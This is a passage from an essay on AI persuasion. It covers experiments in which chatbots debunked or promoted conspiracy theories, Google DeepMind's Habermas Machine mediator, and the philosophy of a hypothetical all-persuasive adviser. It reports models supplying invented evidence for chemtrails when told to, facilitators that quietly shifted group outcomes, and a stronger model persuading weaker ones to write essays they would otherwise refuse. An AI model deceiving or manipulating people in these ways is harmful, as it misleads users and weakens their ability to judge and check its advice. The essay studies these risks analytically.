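Few believers get a full answer to their own reasons. Friends change the subject or lose their temper, and public debunking addresses the average believer. Costello told Neuroscience News that the AI gave page-long, highly detailed explanations in every round. Some conversations became argumentative, and in an article from Carnegie Mellon University he suggested that AI may have an advantage in such exchanges because it is "tireless". One participant, who had written about the Illuminati, said the AI's response was the first they had received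 that "made real, logical, sense".

This kind of persuasion can also be more respectful than the alternatives, because answering a person's evidence assumes that they can weigh a reply. The experiments show that many believers can. If people believe in plots only to satisfy psychological needs, their arguments are symptoms and there is no point in answering them. Treating people this way is close to what Strawson called the objective attitude.

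It is less certain that the change improves their lives. A true belief about vaccines may protect someone's health, but one about Princess Diana's death probably won't. Participants also became more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted their old theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it, some of whom may be friends.

### One belief argued up and then down

The same method can make people believe conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about, then told a model to argue for or against it.

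One participant thought there was a 49% chance that the government was using "chemtrails", chemicals supposedly released from aircraft, to control people's behaviour. The researchers had told OpenAI's GPT-4o to argue for the theory, and it agreed with the participant and supplied invented evidence. The participant first remarked that the chemicals seemed to affect more than behaviour, soon wrote that "we need to stand up to people in power", and ended up 99% confident in the theory.

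The researchers then revealed the deception and started a second conversation, in which GPT-4o corrected the false claims. It explained, for example, that the trails people see are often contrails, or condensed water vapour. The participant's final rating was 10%. This case was unusually dramatic, but the average changes were also large.

| Model and instructions | Rise when arguing for the theory | Fall when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
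|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference to GPT-4o, which tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. Telling it to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief by about two thirds and left its ability to debunk roughly unchanged. It failed to promote the theory in 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. Often it began setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14 points on average in these conversations.

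When the truthful version did argue for a theory, it had 64% of the standard model's effect. Most of its claims were accurate, but it could still choose suggestive facts and leave out their context, as Daphne did about the closed shop. Claude also raised belief more than Gemini did, although its share of false claims was less than half of Gemini's. Misleading people does not require many lies, so a rule against false statements cannot prevent it entirely.

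### Whether truth has an advantage in argument

John Milton asked in 1644, "who ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter?" A modern version of this hope is that true claims have more and better evidence behind them, so arguments that AI makes easy to produce should help truth more than falsehood.

The experiments count against the simplest form of this idea, that listeners can tell the difference. The first two versions of GPT-4o changed belief by about the same amount whether they argued for or against the theories. Participants rated the arguments of the version without safeguards as stronger and more informative when it promoted a theory than when it debunked one, and their trust in AI rose more. Politeness may make this worse. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that people trusted chatbots more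 when they were more conversational, even when their information was "ridiculously wrong".

But these people heard only one side, so this was not the open encounter Milton had in mind. The correction afterwards came closer to one, and it worked. In the first experiment it reduced belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The conditions favoured the correction, though, because people received it immediately, learned from it that the first AI had misled them, and heard no reply to it. None of the experiments had a model promote a theory after another had debunked it, and outside a laboratory people may never receive a correction.

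Debunking also produced large changes in belief more often. In the first experiment, it moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promoting a theory moved only 7% that far. Debunking also had a larger effect on what people were willing to say in public. In the last experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. Debunking reduced the share who would probably post in support of the theory by 24 percentage points. Promoting it raised that share by less than nine points with any model, which could be due to chance. Nobody published these posts, but the result suggests that it may be easier to persuade people of a false theory than to get them to spread it.

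Truth had the clearest advantage over falsehood when the model had to be truthful, because few true claims support a false theory. Whoever builds or instructs the model therefore decides how large that advantage is. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ignored most instructions to promote conspiracy theories and usually argued against the theories instead, so belief fell by 14 points even when the researchers had asked it to raise belief. A propagandist would not tell the model to be truthful, so the company that trains it has to provide the safeguard.

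Without such instructions, chatbots seem to lean towards correcting false claims. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by NPR and NewsGuard using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically, though the AI summaries above search results did worse.

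### Who decides which beliefs need correcting

Someone has to choose the beliefs an AI will argue against. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4 Turbo itself judged whether a participant's statement counted as a conspiracy theory. One statement it accepted as a conspiracy theory was that the US Department of Education was pushing immoral and extreme left-wing ideas on children. This contains factual claims that evidence could test, but also a view about what children should learn, which no fact-checker can show to be false.

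Even purely factual theories can be hard to classify. The most common one in the study was about President Kennedy's assassination. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 1979 that a conspiracy had probably killed him, relying partly on a sound recording that other experts later rejected. Someone who still finds that conclusion plausible is in a very different position from someone who thinks the Earth is flat.

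A model might refuse to argue against a claim it can identify as true. About 1% of participants in the second experiment named plots that had really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret research into mind control. The model had the same instruction to change their minds, but their belief did not detectably fall. This is encouraging, but the group was far too small to prove much, and the result covers only plots already recorded in history books. In 1960, when MK Ultra was still secret, an AI that talked people out of believing in it would have helped the cover-up.

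These difficulties do not rule out correcting people's beliefs, but they are a reason to argue against particular factual claims instead of whole outlooks, and to show where the evidence comes from. They are also a reason not to let one company's model do all the correcting, since its mistakes would reach everyone at once.

### Being right without understanding why

The chemtrails participant ended up with a more accurate belief than they started with. Yet their belief had gone from 49 to 99 and then to 10 in one sitting, each time following whichever AI had spoken last. They may have understood the subject no better than someone who had guessed correctly. John Stuart Mill warned in *On Liberty* (1859) that even a true opinion becomes a "dead dogma" if people never properly discuss it.

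Costello, Pennycook and Rand reasonably reply that people seem to have thought about the arguments, since the change in belief lasted two months and spread slightly to theories nobody had discussed. But the researchers also mixed three real conspiracies in with 15 theories they classed as false, and the conversations did not clearly make people better at telling them apart. Participants may just have become a little more sceptical in general.

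Most people who accept the moon landings couldn't explain the radiation belts either. They trust engineers, historians and teachers, and are usually right to. It would be unfair to demand that a former believer understand more than everyone else. The real weakness is that someone who has learned to trust a well-informed chatbot has little protection against the next one, which may have different instructions.

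### Correction, disagreement and paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good without their consent. Philosophers disagree about whether offering someone reasons can count as interference. Whether it does seems to depend more on the circumstances than on the aim.

Suppose Daniel says over lunch that NASA faked the moon landings. Ruth tells him he is wrong and explains that the astronauts crossed the radiation belts quickly. Even if she is doing this entirely for his benefit, it is still ordinary disagreement. He raised the subject, he can answer back or talk about something else, and he may make a point she has to concede.

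Now suppose Daniel asks a cooking assistant for a soup recipe, and the company that made it has told it to steer the conversation to the moon whenever it talks to someone like him. Even if every fact it gave him were true, this would be paternalistic, because he didn't ask for help with his beliefs and the company has decided, without telling him, that he needs it. His arguments couldn't change the assistant's aim either, because the only outcome it will accept is that he is persuaded.

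The participants in 2024 were somewhere in between. They had agreed to take part in research, knew they were talking to an AI and could dispute what it said. The published procedure mentions no advance warning that the AI would try to change their minds, though its first reply must have made that fairly obvious. But the AI was instructed to persuade them whatever they said, whereas an honest opponent would also have been willing to learn from them.

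Costello, Pennycook and Rand suggested two ways to use such dialogues in public. One is to show an accurate summary when someone searches for a conspiracy theory, which is hardly paternalistic because the person has asked a question. The other is to have AI accounts reply to people who post false theories. If the accounts are labelled and people can block them, their replies are much like those of any stranger who disagrees online. But if a platform made people finish a debunking conversation before they could post again, it would override their choice.

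Sometimes the main reason for correcting a belief is to protect other people. Antisemitic theories endanger Jews, and a parent who thinks vaccines are a plot may leave a child unvaccinated. Persuasion for this reason isn't paternalistic, and the stakes can justify more persistence. But a persuader who is worried about the child should say so rather than present the conversation as a favour to the parent.

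It may also be possible to correct people without trying to win. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports an experiment in which giving people a large amount of accurate, balanced information about elections durably raised Republicans' confidence that widespread fraud had not affected the 2020 and 2024 elections. An AI could do the same for Daniel by setting out the evidence on the moon landings, including whatever still puzzles people, and answering his questions. If he still thought NASA had faked them, it could leave the matter there.

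## An AI mediator: social skill used to reach agreement

In nearly all the cases so far, the AI or its owner wanted a particular result. A mediator wants the people in a dispute to reach an agreement they can all accept, and should have no stake in its terms. Good human mediators rely heavily on predicting how each person will react to a proposal. Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI system called the Habermas Machine to mediate political disagreements in this way, and it did somewhat better than people they had trained for the task.

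### How the machine chooses a statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe the system in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Small groups of British residents, usually five people, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote a short paragraph giving an opinion, usually with reasons. One language model drafted 16 statements that might express the group's common ground. A second, smaller model used each member's paragraph to predict how that member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined these predictions to pick a winner.

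The system repeated this simulated election several times to produce several winning statements, which the members then ranked themselves. They privately criticised the top-ranked statement, and the system used their criticisms to write revised statements for them to rank. Each question took about 15 minutes. The members knew that an algorithm had written the statements.

Suppose Ruth, Daniel and their neighbour Maya disagree about a proposal to close their street to cars because it has a school. Ruth wants it closed all day, Daniel drives for a living and wants it open, and Maya mainly wants the children to be safe. The first model drafts two statements, and the second predicts how strongly each person would agree with each statement, on a scale from 0 to 10.

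| | Draft A: close it at school drop-off and pick-up | Draft B: close it all day, with permits for residents | Predicted first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2 | 9 | B |
| Daniel | 5 | 3 | A |
| Maya | 7 | 6 | A |

Draft A wins by two votes to one. If the system added up the scores instead, B would win by 18 to 14, because Ruth feels so strongly. A rule that counted only the lowest score would also choose B, whose lowest score is 3, compared with 2 for A. DeepMind tried both kinds of rule in an earlier system. Adding up scores assumes that one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's, and it rewards people who exaggerate. But rankings leave out how much Ruth minds, so the designers make a moral choice whichever rule they pick.

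With three or more drafts, majority preferences can form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, in effect breaks such a cycle by ignoring the narrowest win. It also prevents nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote.

The result depends on how well the second model predicts people's preferences. If it wrongly predicted that Maya would prefer B, B would win even though two of the three prefer A. In the follow-up *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn that such mistakes may be more common for people who write in non-standard English or have trouble expressing their views. They also report that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to producing statements people endorsed. The prediction model was small and old, but the researchers had trained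 it on real people's rankings, and it did better than a much larger, newer model without that training. So the system succeeded mainly by predicting how people would react, as Ruth did when she noticed the child seat and talked about airbags.

### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers chose one member of each of 75 groups to write statements, gave them some training, and promised them a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the machine's. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, but people still endorsed them more after the researchers allowed for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, though no fairer as summaries. The machine's advantage was modest, and the human mediators were not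 professionals and did not get to revise their statements in response to criticism.

The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of a group on the smaller side of a question from the percentage on the larger side, so a group split four to one scored 60. This score rose by about eight points on average after people used the AI mediator. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

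In a separate experiment, people who only read and rated each other's opinions moved no closer to agreement. This suggests that the mediator's statements mattered. It doesn't show that the AI works better than conversation, because those people never talked to each other. Opinions also converged when a group preferred the human mediator's statement, so the procedure may explain more of the convergence than the AI does.

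The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as majority ones. Minorities made up 29% of the people in divided groups on average, and an analysis of the wording found that the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29. After the round of criticism, the weight rose to 0.36, which was more than their share of the group. People's own opinions still tended to move towards the majority. The larger side grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, and the smaller side grew in 20% to 26%.

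The researchers also held an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK, and found a similar reduction in division. On some questions, separate groups moved in the same direction. Support for having fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not move. No policy depended on the assembly, and the follow-up leaves open whether people would take part in good faith if a policy did depend on it.

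### What people lose by failing to agree

A good argument for building socially skilled AI is that people lose a great deal when they fail to agree. If Ruth and Daniel had stuck to their opening prices for her car, they would have lost a sale that suited them both.

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a research programme on such failures in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. One of their examples is preparing for pandemics. Countries would gain by reporting outbreaks promptly and sharing medical supplies, but each has reason to fear that the others will back out in a crisis. Covid-19 killed millions of people and, by the paper's estimate, did tens of trillions of dollars of economic damage, so even slightly better cooperation would be worth a lot.

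Agreement can also come too late. Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe how American patients, doctors and advocates worked out new rules for allocating donated kidneys. The rules won wide praise, but the process took 20 years.

Dafoe and colleagues say that cooperation requires understanding other people, communicating with them, making commitments they can rely on, and having institutions that support all this. An AI that models people well could help most with the first two. Negotiators often miss terms that everyone would prefer to no deal, because each side hides what it would accept. A mediator that both sides trusted with this information could search through far more combinations of terms than a person could. It would not need to trick anyone, because it would be looking for terms that serve both sides, and each side could compare its proposal with what it would get otherwise, and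 refuse.

The Habermas Machine supports only part of this argument, because people can endorse a paragraph about asylum policy without giving anything up. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave groups a task with a right answer. The 138 groups of three chatted online about which of three job candidates to hire. Each member had different information pointing to a different candidate, so they could identify the best one only by pooling what they knew. In two thirds of the groups, an AI facilitator that did not know which candidate was best summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against agreeing too soon.

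All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of the groups with a facilitator and 32.6% of those without one. Facilitated groups were more likely to be unanimous about any choice, which may explain part of the gain. The members also all wanted the same outcome, unlike a buyer and a seller. But the experiment shows that an AI can help people reach a better decision without making it for them.

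### When the same skills do harm

Dafoe and colleagues warn that the skills that help people cooperate also help them to deceive, threaten and exclude others. Someone who understands what you want also knows where you are vulnerable. Learning to send messages that people accept as honest helps liars as well as honest speakers. Being able to commit to a course of action makes both your promises and your threats more believable. Even sincere cooperation can hurt outsiders. If an AI mediator helped ten landlords agree on higher rents, all ten would be pleased, but their tenants would have to pay more.

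The paper nevertheless proposes that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to do more good than harm. Cooperation by definition benefits its participants, and few people are left out if nearly everyone gets better at it. Gains in coercive skill should largely cancel out, as when two chess players both train, whereas gains in cooperative skill add up. The paper also points to history, where larger cooperative groups, from tribes to cities to states, seem to have done better than smaller rivalrous ones.

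The claim that coercive skills cancel out is less convincing for deception than for threats. Two neighbours who can threaten each other equally well may leave each other alone. But getting better at lying doesn't necessarily make someone better at spotting lies, and the people who talked to Hackenburg's AI persuaders could hardly tell their true claims from their false ones. The historical argument also has a gap, because a state can flourish while treating many of the people in it terribly.

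The proposal is more plausible for skills that favour honesty, which Dafoe and colleagues suggest looking for. Trusted mediators are one of their examples, but they have to deserve that trust. A mediator that secretly worked for a landlord would learn the highest rent the tenant could pay, because she would tell it in confidence.

### Bland and slanted wording

A system that seeks approval may get it with statements that have little content. Ruth, Daniel and Maya might all rank "Our street should be safe and convenient for everyone" first, even though agreeing on it would change nothing about the street. The machine's statements were informative in groups of five, but Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that much larger groups might get "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each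 table, and then combining the results ten tables at a time. People could check each step, but an opinion held by one person at every table might be lost in the first step.

Slanted wording would be harder to notice. In the citizens' assembly, the researchers found no clear evidence that groups moved towards the side the machine's statements favoured. That is reassuring, but the test measured only whether a statement leaned towards yes or no. A mediator can also influence people by what it emphasises or leaves out.

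In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested other systems as facilitators while 879 people, in groups of three, discussed how to divide real donations between charities. The AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having a facilitator and often said it made the discussion more inclusive, although participation was no more equal. They also trusted the process more in the conditions where the facilitators influenced the result. The analysis of these shifts was exploratory, so it needs repeating. If it is right, how happy people are with a mediator is a poor guide to whether it is neutral, just as Haiku users' views of their deals were a poor guide to whether they had overpaid.

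The Habermas Machine assumes that people state their opinions sincerely, but participants can also try to influence it by misstating them. Ruth might be content with a closure at school times but write that she will accept nothing less than a permanent ban on cars, hoping to pull the compromise towards her. The revised statements gave minorities more than their share of influence, so pretending to be a determined dissenter might work. Tessler, Evans and colleagues expect that some people could learn such tricks by using the system repeatedly.

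### Whether people have to reach agreement themselves

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the machine's participants never argue with each other, since they write alone and rank statements alone. Democratic deliberation is supposed to affect what people want, because they have to justify their wishes to others and may find they can't. On this view, the machine takes people's preferences as they are and looks for the wording that satisfies them best. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, thinks AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces.

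Suppose the machine gets all three neighbours to accept the closure at school times. If they had talked instead, Daniel might have heard that a van nearly hit Maya's son, and Maya might have learned that Daniel loses customers when he is late. They could have reached the same agreement with a better understanding of each other, which would help the next time they disagreed. Tessler, Evans and colleagues accept that their method may not build the trust and empathy that people develop face to face, and that a policy may fail in practice without that trust and empathy.

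But human mediators often carry proposals between people in separate rooms, and hardly anyone thinks a divorce settlement is worthless because a mediator drafted it. Privacy also protects people who would keep quiet in a meeting or say what their friends wanted to hear. The participants could criticise the first winning statement before the machine revised it. In surveys, they mostly felt they had influenced the result and almost never felt pressured to adopt a view. The objection is therefore strongest for neighbours, colleagues and families, who have to keep dealing with each other, and weaker for a thousand strangers who need a common text and would otherwise never discuss it.

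*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI was running it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, the resulting agreement might appear to have wider support than it does.

### Communicative action or a search for approval

Habermas rejected the connection. According to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), he told the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that his name was apparently being used for promotion and that the researchers had misunderstood his theory. DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use the name for any project or service in future.

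The researchers credited Habermas with the view that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Palomo Hernández points out that in 2022 Habermas called consensus "unattainable". Habermas required that people be willing to be convinced when they argue, and that any decision stay open to challenge. People can meet both requirements and still disagree.

By this standard the machine does not engage in communicative action. It picks a statement because it predicts people will rank it highly, and it would leave out a true and relevant point if that improved the ranking. When Maya objects to a statement, her objection changes the machine's prediction of what she will accept but doesn't convince it of anything. In this respect the machine resembles Mills's manipulator, who cares about reasons only for their effects. But a manipulator wants a particular outcome, and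 the machine has no preferred policy for the street. It is therefore more accurate to say that the machine optimises for approval than that it engages in "strategic action".

People using the mediator might still be engaging in communicative action with each other, since they give reasons, read a statement that draws on everyone's reasons, and can object that it is false or unfair. Whether this amounts to a real exchange depends on how much of their reasoning the statement conveys. Maya learns Daniel's reason if the statement mentions that some residents need to drive for work, but not if it mentions only that residents have different needs. A mediator could also report that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which Tessler, Evans and colleagues count as a kind of common ground. This would partly answer Palomo Hernández's complaint that the machine cannot end in honest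 disagreement.

Other systems leave the arguing to people, so any agreement they reach is their own. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive political conversation an assistant that suggested wordings they could accept, change or ignore. The other person reported a better conversation, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, though neither changed position on the policy. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Revel (2026) had people think through their own views with a chatbot before joining a group discussion. Across 391 groups, this improved the quality of discussion more than reflecting alone did, especially where members disagreed. The effects were fairly small.

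*Habermolt* (2026) instead proposes AI representatives that deliberate for people, because even with an AI mediator, people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. If Ruth, Daniel and Maya each sent one, their representatives might agree to close the street, and the three might not find out until the sign went up.

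## A benevolent adviser that could persuade anyone: power without misuse

Maya's mother can no longer live alone, and Maya asks an AI adviser whether to look for a care home. It sets out the costs, asks what her mother wants and leaves the decision to Maya. It could have talked her into either choice in ten minutes. It could persuade almost anyone of almost anything, but it means well and seldom does so. It hasn't deceived Maya, pressed her or hidden anything from her. If something is still wrong with her position, the problem must be the ability itself.

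Nobody has built such an adviser. The idea owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which named six "superpowers" that a future AI might have. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists social manipulation among them, along with hacking, strategy and economic productivity. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. The chapter is about an AI that aims to take control. An adviser with no such aim raises an older question, which Roman writers asked about slaves with kind masters.

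### A kind master is still a master

The Romans held that a slave with a kind master was still unfree, because the slave could do as he liked only while the master allowed it. The philosopher Philip Pettit, who has done much to revive this view, told the magazine Persuasion that being free basically meant being free of a "boss". In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit builds on Isaiah Berlin's comparison of freedom to a set of open doors. He argues that open doors are not enough if a doorkeeper could shut any of them at will, because anyone who walks through does so with the doorkeeper's permission.

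Applied to the adviser, Pettit's account gives the following argument:

1. People are unfree in a choice if another agent has the power to interfere with it at will, even if that agent never does.
2. Deceiving people about an option, or manipulating how they understand it, interferes with their choice.
3. The adviser could deceive or manipulate almost anyone about almost any choice.
4. Only its own goodwill stops it.
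5. The adviser is an agent and knows that it has this power.
6. Therefore almost everyone is unfree in almost every choice, however well the adviser behaves.

The first two premises follow *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026), which defines interference as removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Pettit is most concerned about basic liberties, such as speaking one's mind, choosing where to live and associating with others, and the adviser's power would extend to all of them.

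Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, reaches a similar conclusion about any superintelligent machine. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow replies that "the pets of kind owners are still pets", even if they have the run of the house.

The philosopher Ian Carter argues that Pettit's idea of freedom makes no difference in practice to judgements of how free someone is. If the adviser will almost certainly never interfere with Maya, she seems about as free as she was without it. Pettit answers that the probability of interference is one ground for concern and being under someone's power is another, which remains however small the probability is. This answer makes the disagreement clear but would not persuade anyone who cares only about the probability.

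A better defence of Pettit is that people change their behaviour around those who have power over them. An employee whose boss could fire her for her opinions watches what she says, even if he has never fired anyone. Sparrow expects people to pander to a powerful AI in the same way. But Maya has little reason to flatter an adviser that doesn't take offence, so this problem may be small in her case.

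Pettit's paper responds to Niko Kolodny, who thinks the real evil is inferiority, or standing beneath another person in a hierarchy. By his account, unequal power makes someone inferior only if the stronger person uses or welcomes it, or the weaker one submits to it. Inferiority also exists only between human beings, so a modest adviser that Maya treats as a useful tool would not make her anyone's inferior. Kolodny's view fits the common feeling that owning a clever machine isn't humiliating, though it has little bearing on whether the machine is safe.

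Persuasive power is also more worrying than a master's power in one way, because Maya can't easily tell whether the adviser has steered her, whereas a slave knows whether his master has left him alone. The adviser could even have given her the belief that it means well. As Deller points out, being convinced by a highly persuasive AI is poor evidence that it is right. So even someone who cares only about the probability of misuse has reason to fear the unused ability, because the people at risk can't estimate that probability from their own experience.

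### Whether words can dominate

Unlike a master, who can lock a door, an adviser can only talk. If it gives Maya good reasons to choose a care home and she acts on them, her choice is better informed, and it seems odd to say that anything has interfered with her.

Pettit can accept this, because his definition of interference covers deception and manipulation but not honest argument. He also accepts that free people can differ in influence, as when some can speak to millions through the mass media, although he would limit who controls those media. An adviser that could persuade people only with good reasons would therefore have no power to interfere, however eloquent it was.

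But that adviser's power to persuade would be limited, because good reasons don't support every conclusion. If the adviser could have talked Maya into either decision, at least one of those conversations would probably have relied on something other than good reasons, such as leaving out awkward facts, as Anna did with Bob.

The reply is an argument for building a different adviser, one that cannot mislead people and so has less power over them than one that merely chooses not to. Telling a model to be truthful only partly removes its ability to mislead, as the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories showed.

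Maya could also stop consulting the adviser, whereas a slave could not leave. Kolodny thinks unequal power is less objectionable when people can easily escape it. But stopping would protect only Maya's own beliefs. If her brother, her mother's doctor and the local council all consult the adviser, it could still persuade them and so decide what happens to her mother.

### Whether the master is the machine or its owner

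In Pettit's argument, only something with a will can dominate people, so a storm can ruin Maya's plans without dominating her. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue that automated systems can't dominate people either, for the same reason. They had in mind governments using software to apply rules, for example on parole or traffic fines. They think this could make people freer, since nobody's fate would depend on an official's mood or on showing the official enough respect.

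A system that could persuade anyone is harder to class with traffic cameras. Pettit's 2026 paper counts something as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. He distinguishes lifeguards, who have a ready plan for each kind of emergency, from the council that employs them, which works out new plans as problems arise. His examples are groups of people, but the definition doesn't mention consciousness or a human body. An adviser that could find a way to persuade each new listener would meet the definition, and would be more like the council than the lifeguards.

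Pettit adds that an agent must know about its power to dominate anyone. Under this requirement, a company that had never tested how persuasive its AI adviser was would not dominate its customers through it, but might begin to do so once it saw the results of a test. Yet the customers would be no safer before the test than after it. The requirement makes sense for a person who has no idea that he could ruin his neighbour, but it is too generous to a company that could easily find out how persuasive its adviser is.

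An adviser with no will of its own can still carry out its owner's. Sparks and Jayaram accept that a bank's lending software would transmit the bankers' will if customers had no influence over the bankers and could not challenge the software's decisions. They think automation reduces domination only if the public's representatives introduce it, people can contest the results, and the system relies on factors that everyone can accept. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) argues that advertising and social media algorithms already fail such tests, because they shape what people do and think and their users cannot hold the companies to account. National governments also struggle to do so, because the companies operate across borders and change their products quickly.

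If the company can change the adviser's goals overnight, Maya depends on the goodwill of its directors and of anyone who might buy the company. The adviser's kindness then gives her little security, because other people can change it. But if nobody could change its goals, she would depend on the adviser itself. Whether the company or the adviser is her master matters mainly for deciding whom the law should restrain.

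### Checks on power, and why people trust surgeons

Pettit thinks a government can tax and imprison people without dominating them, provided that citizens control it. His 1997 conditions, which Sparrow quotes, are that the powerful have to follow the interests of the people affected, as those people see them, and that those people can contest decisions effectively. A benevolent adviser fails the first condition because it follows people's interests only by choice.

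Even if its makers could guarantee that the adviser would never want to harm anyone, Sparrow holds that people would still be unfree, because it could harm them if it wanted to. Sparrow admits that this stretches the idea of domination to its limits. On this view, people would be free only if the machine were unable to want to harm them. Sparrow adds that building such a machine would permanently fix its understanding of people's interests, including any mistakes. Sparrow may be right about the mistakes, but the difference between never wanting to do harm and being unable to want to is a very small basis for deciding whether people are free.

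A more practical problem is that the adviser's decisions would be hard to contest. Citizens contest a government's decisions by arguing against them, and this adviser would win the argument. If Maya complained that it had steered her, it could convince her that it hadn't. Useful checks would have to work even when the adviser had convinced everyone present. For example, outsiders could compare its past advice with what happened, or the law could bar it from certain subjects.

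People can also give others power over them without losing their freedom, if they keep control of the arrangement. Hamilton repeats Pettit's example of an alcoholic who may thank a friend for locking the drinks cupboard. Ruth could ask the adviser to talk her out of smoking whenever she wants a cigarette. She remains in charge as long as she can cancel the arrangement, so the adviser must not try to talk her out of cancelling it.

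One objection is that people already rely on experts who outmatch them, and hardly anyone concludes that this makes them slaves. A surgeon could talk most patients into a needless operation, and a lawyer could talk most clients into a hopeless lawsuit.

But patients have protections besides the surgeon's goodwill. They can get a second opinion from other surgeons, and courts and licensing bodies can punish abuse. A surgeon's authority is also confined to surgery, so it gives him no special power over how his patients vote or whom they marry. Kolodny thinks such limits make unequal power less objectionable.

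Sparks and Jayaram discuss an example from the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke that shows why the chance of punishment matters. A mugger in a park could overpower men as well as women, but in a sexist society the authorities would punish him for attacking a man and might not for attacking a woman. Gädeke concludes that only the women suffer domination, because only they lack the standing to have their complaints taken seriously. Someone misled by the adviser would also need that standing, and it is unclear who would listen to her if she had freely agreed with everything it told her.

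These protections reduce a power without abolishing it. Sparks and Jayaram point out that when police officers have discretion to search people, those people are at the mercy of the officers' judgement, even if the law allows complaints. Pettit also treats domination as a matter of degree, depending partly on how difficult or dangerous interference would be. By his test, people have enough protection if they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Most patients can do this with a surgeon. An AI adviser with a narrow subject, competitors and a regulator might also pass, but the imagined adviser has none of these.

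### Rival advisers and personal defenders

If several companies sold equally persuasive advisers, Maya could ask one whether another had misled her, and each company would have an incentive to expose its rivals' mistakes. But each adviser could convince her, so she might end up agreeing with whichever spoke last, like the chemtrails participant. The advisers might also share faults if they all ran on models from one of the few companies able to build them.

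Kolodny raises a more general difficulty. If the mere possibility of interference is enough for domination, adding rivals could never end domination, because the rivals could always join forces. Pettit replies that an agent that can interfere now is different from several agents that might one day form a group able to interfere. He and Frank Lovett give the example of a café full of hostile racists. The racists dominate a customer if each knows the others would help him throw the customer out, but not if acting together has never occurred to them. Pettit's reply seems right, and it means that rival advisers could make people freer as long as the advisers were really independent of each other.

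Daniel could instead have a personal defender, an AI that reads what other systems send him and warns him about tricks, but it would have to be hard to fool. Maritaca AI's *Persuasion by artificial intelligence* reports tests in which one language model tried to persuade another in long conversations, and the stronger model won. The weaker models wrote essays against the scientific consensus, which they would have refused to do if simply asked. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Collins and colleagues (2026) warn that AI agents working online routinely meet others who may influence them, for instance through advice on a message board. If Daniel can afford only a weak defender, a strong persuader might win it over, and Daniel would then hear bad advice from a source he trusted.

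However, the defender could protect Daniel without winning a debate. It could look up the facts, point out what a message omits, or make him wait a day before he signs anything. Spam filters protect people from fraudsters even though they can't write a convincing letter. The possible defences in *Risks from AI persuasion* include learning to distinguish manipulative systems from honest ones, not building systems that are too good at persuasion, and not letting people spend too much time with AI.

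A defender would itself have power over Daniel, because it would choose what he sees and he would have little reason to doubt it. He would be replacing many possible manipulators with one. That could still be worthwhile if he can choose his defender and easily replace it, and if the company that sells it earns nothing from the people trying to persuade him.

### When everyone makes the same honest mistake

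Domination would be a problem even if the adviser were always right. If it is sincere but sometimes wrong, a separate problem is that everyone who trusts it will make the same mistakes.

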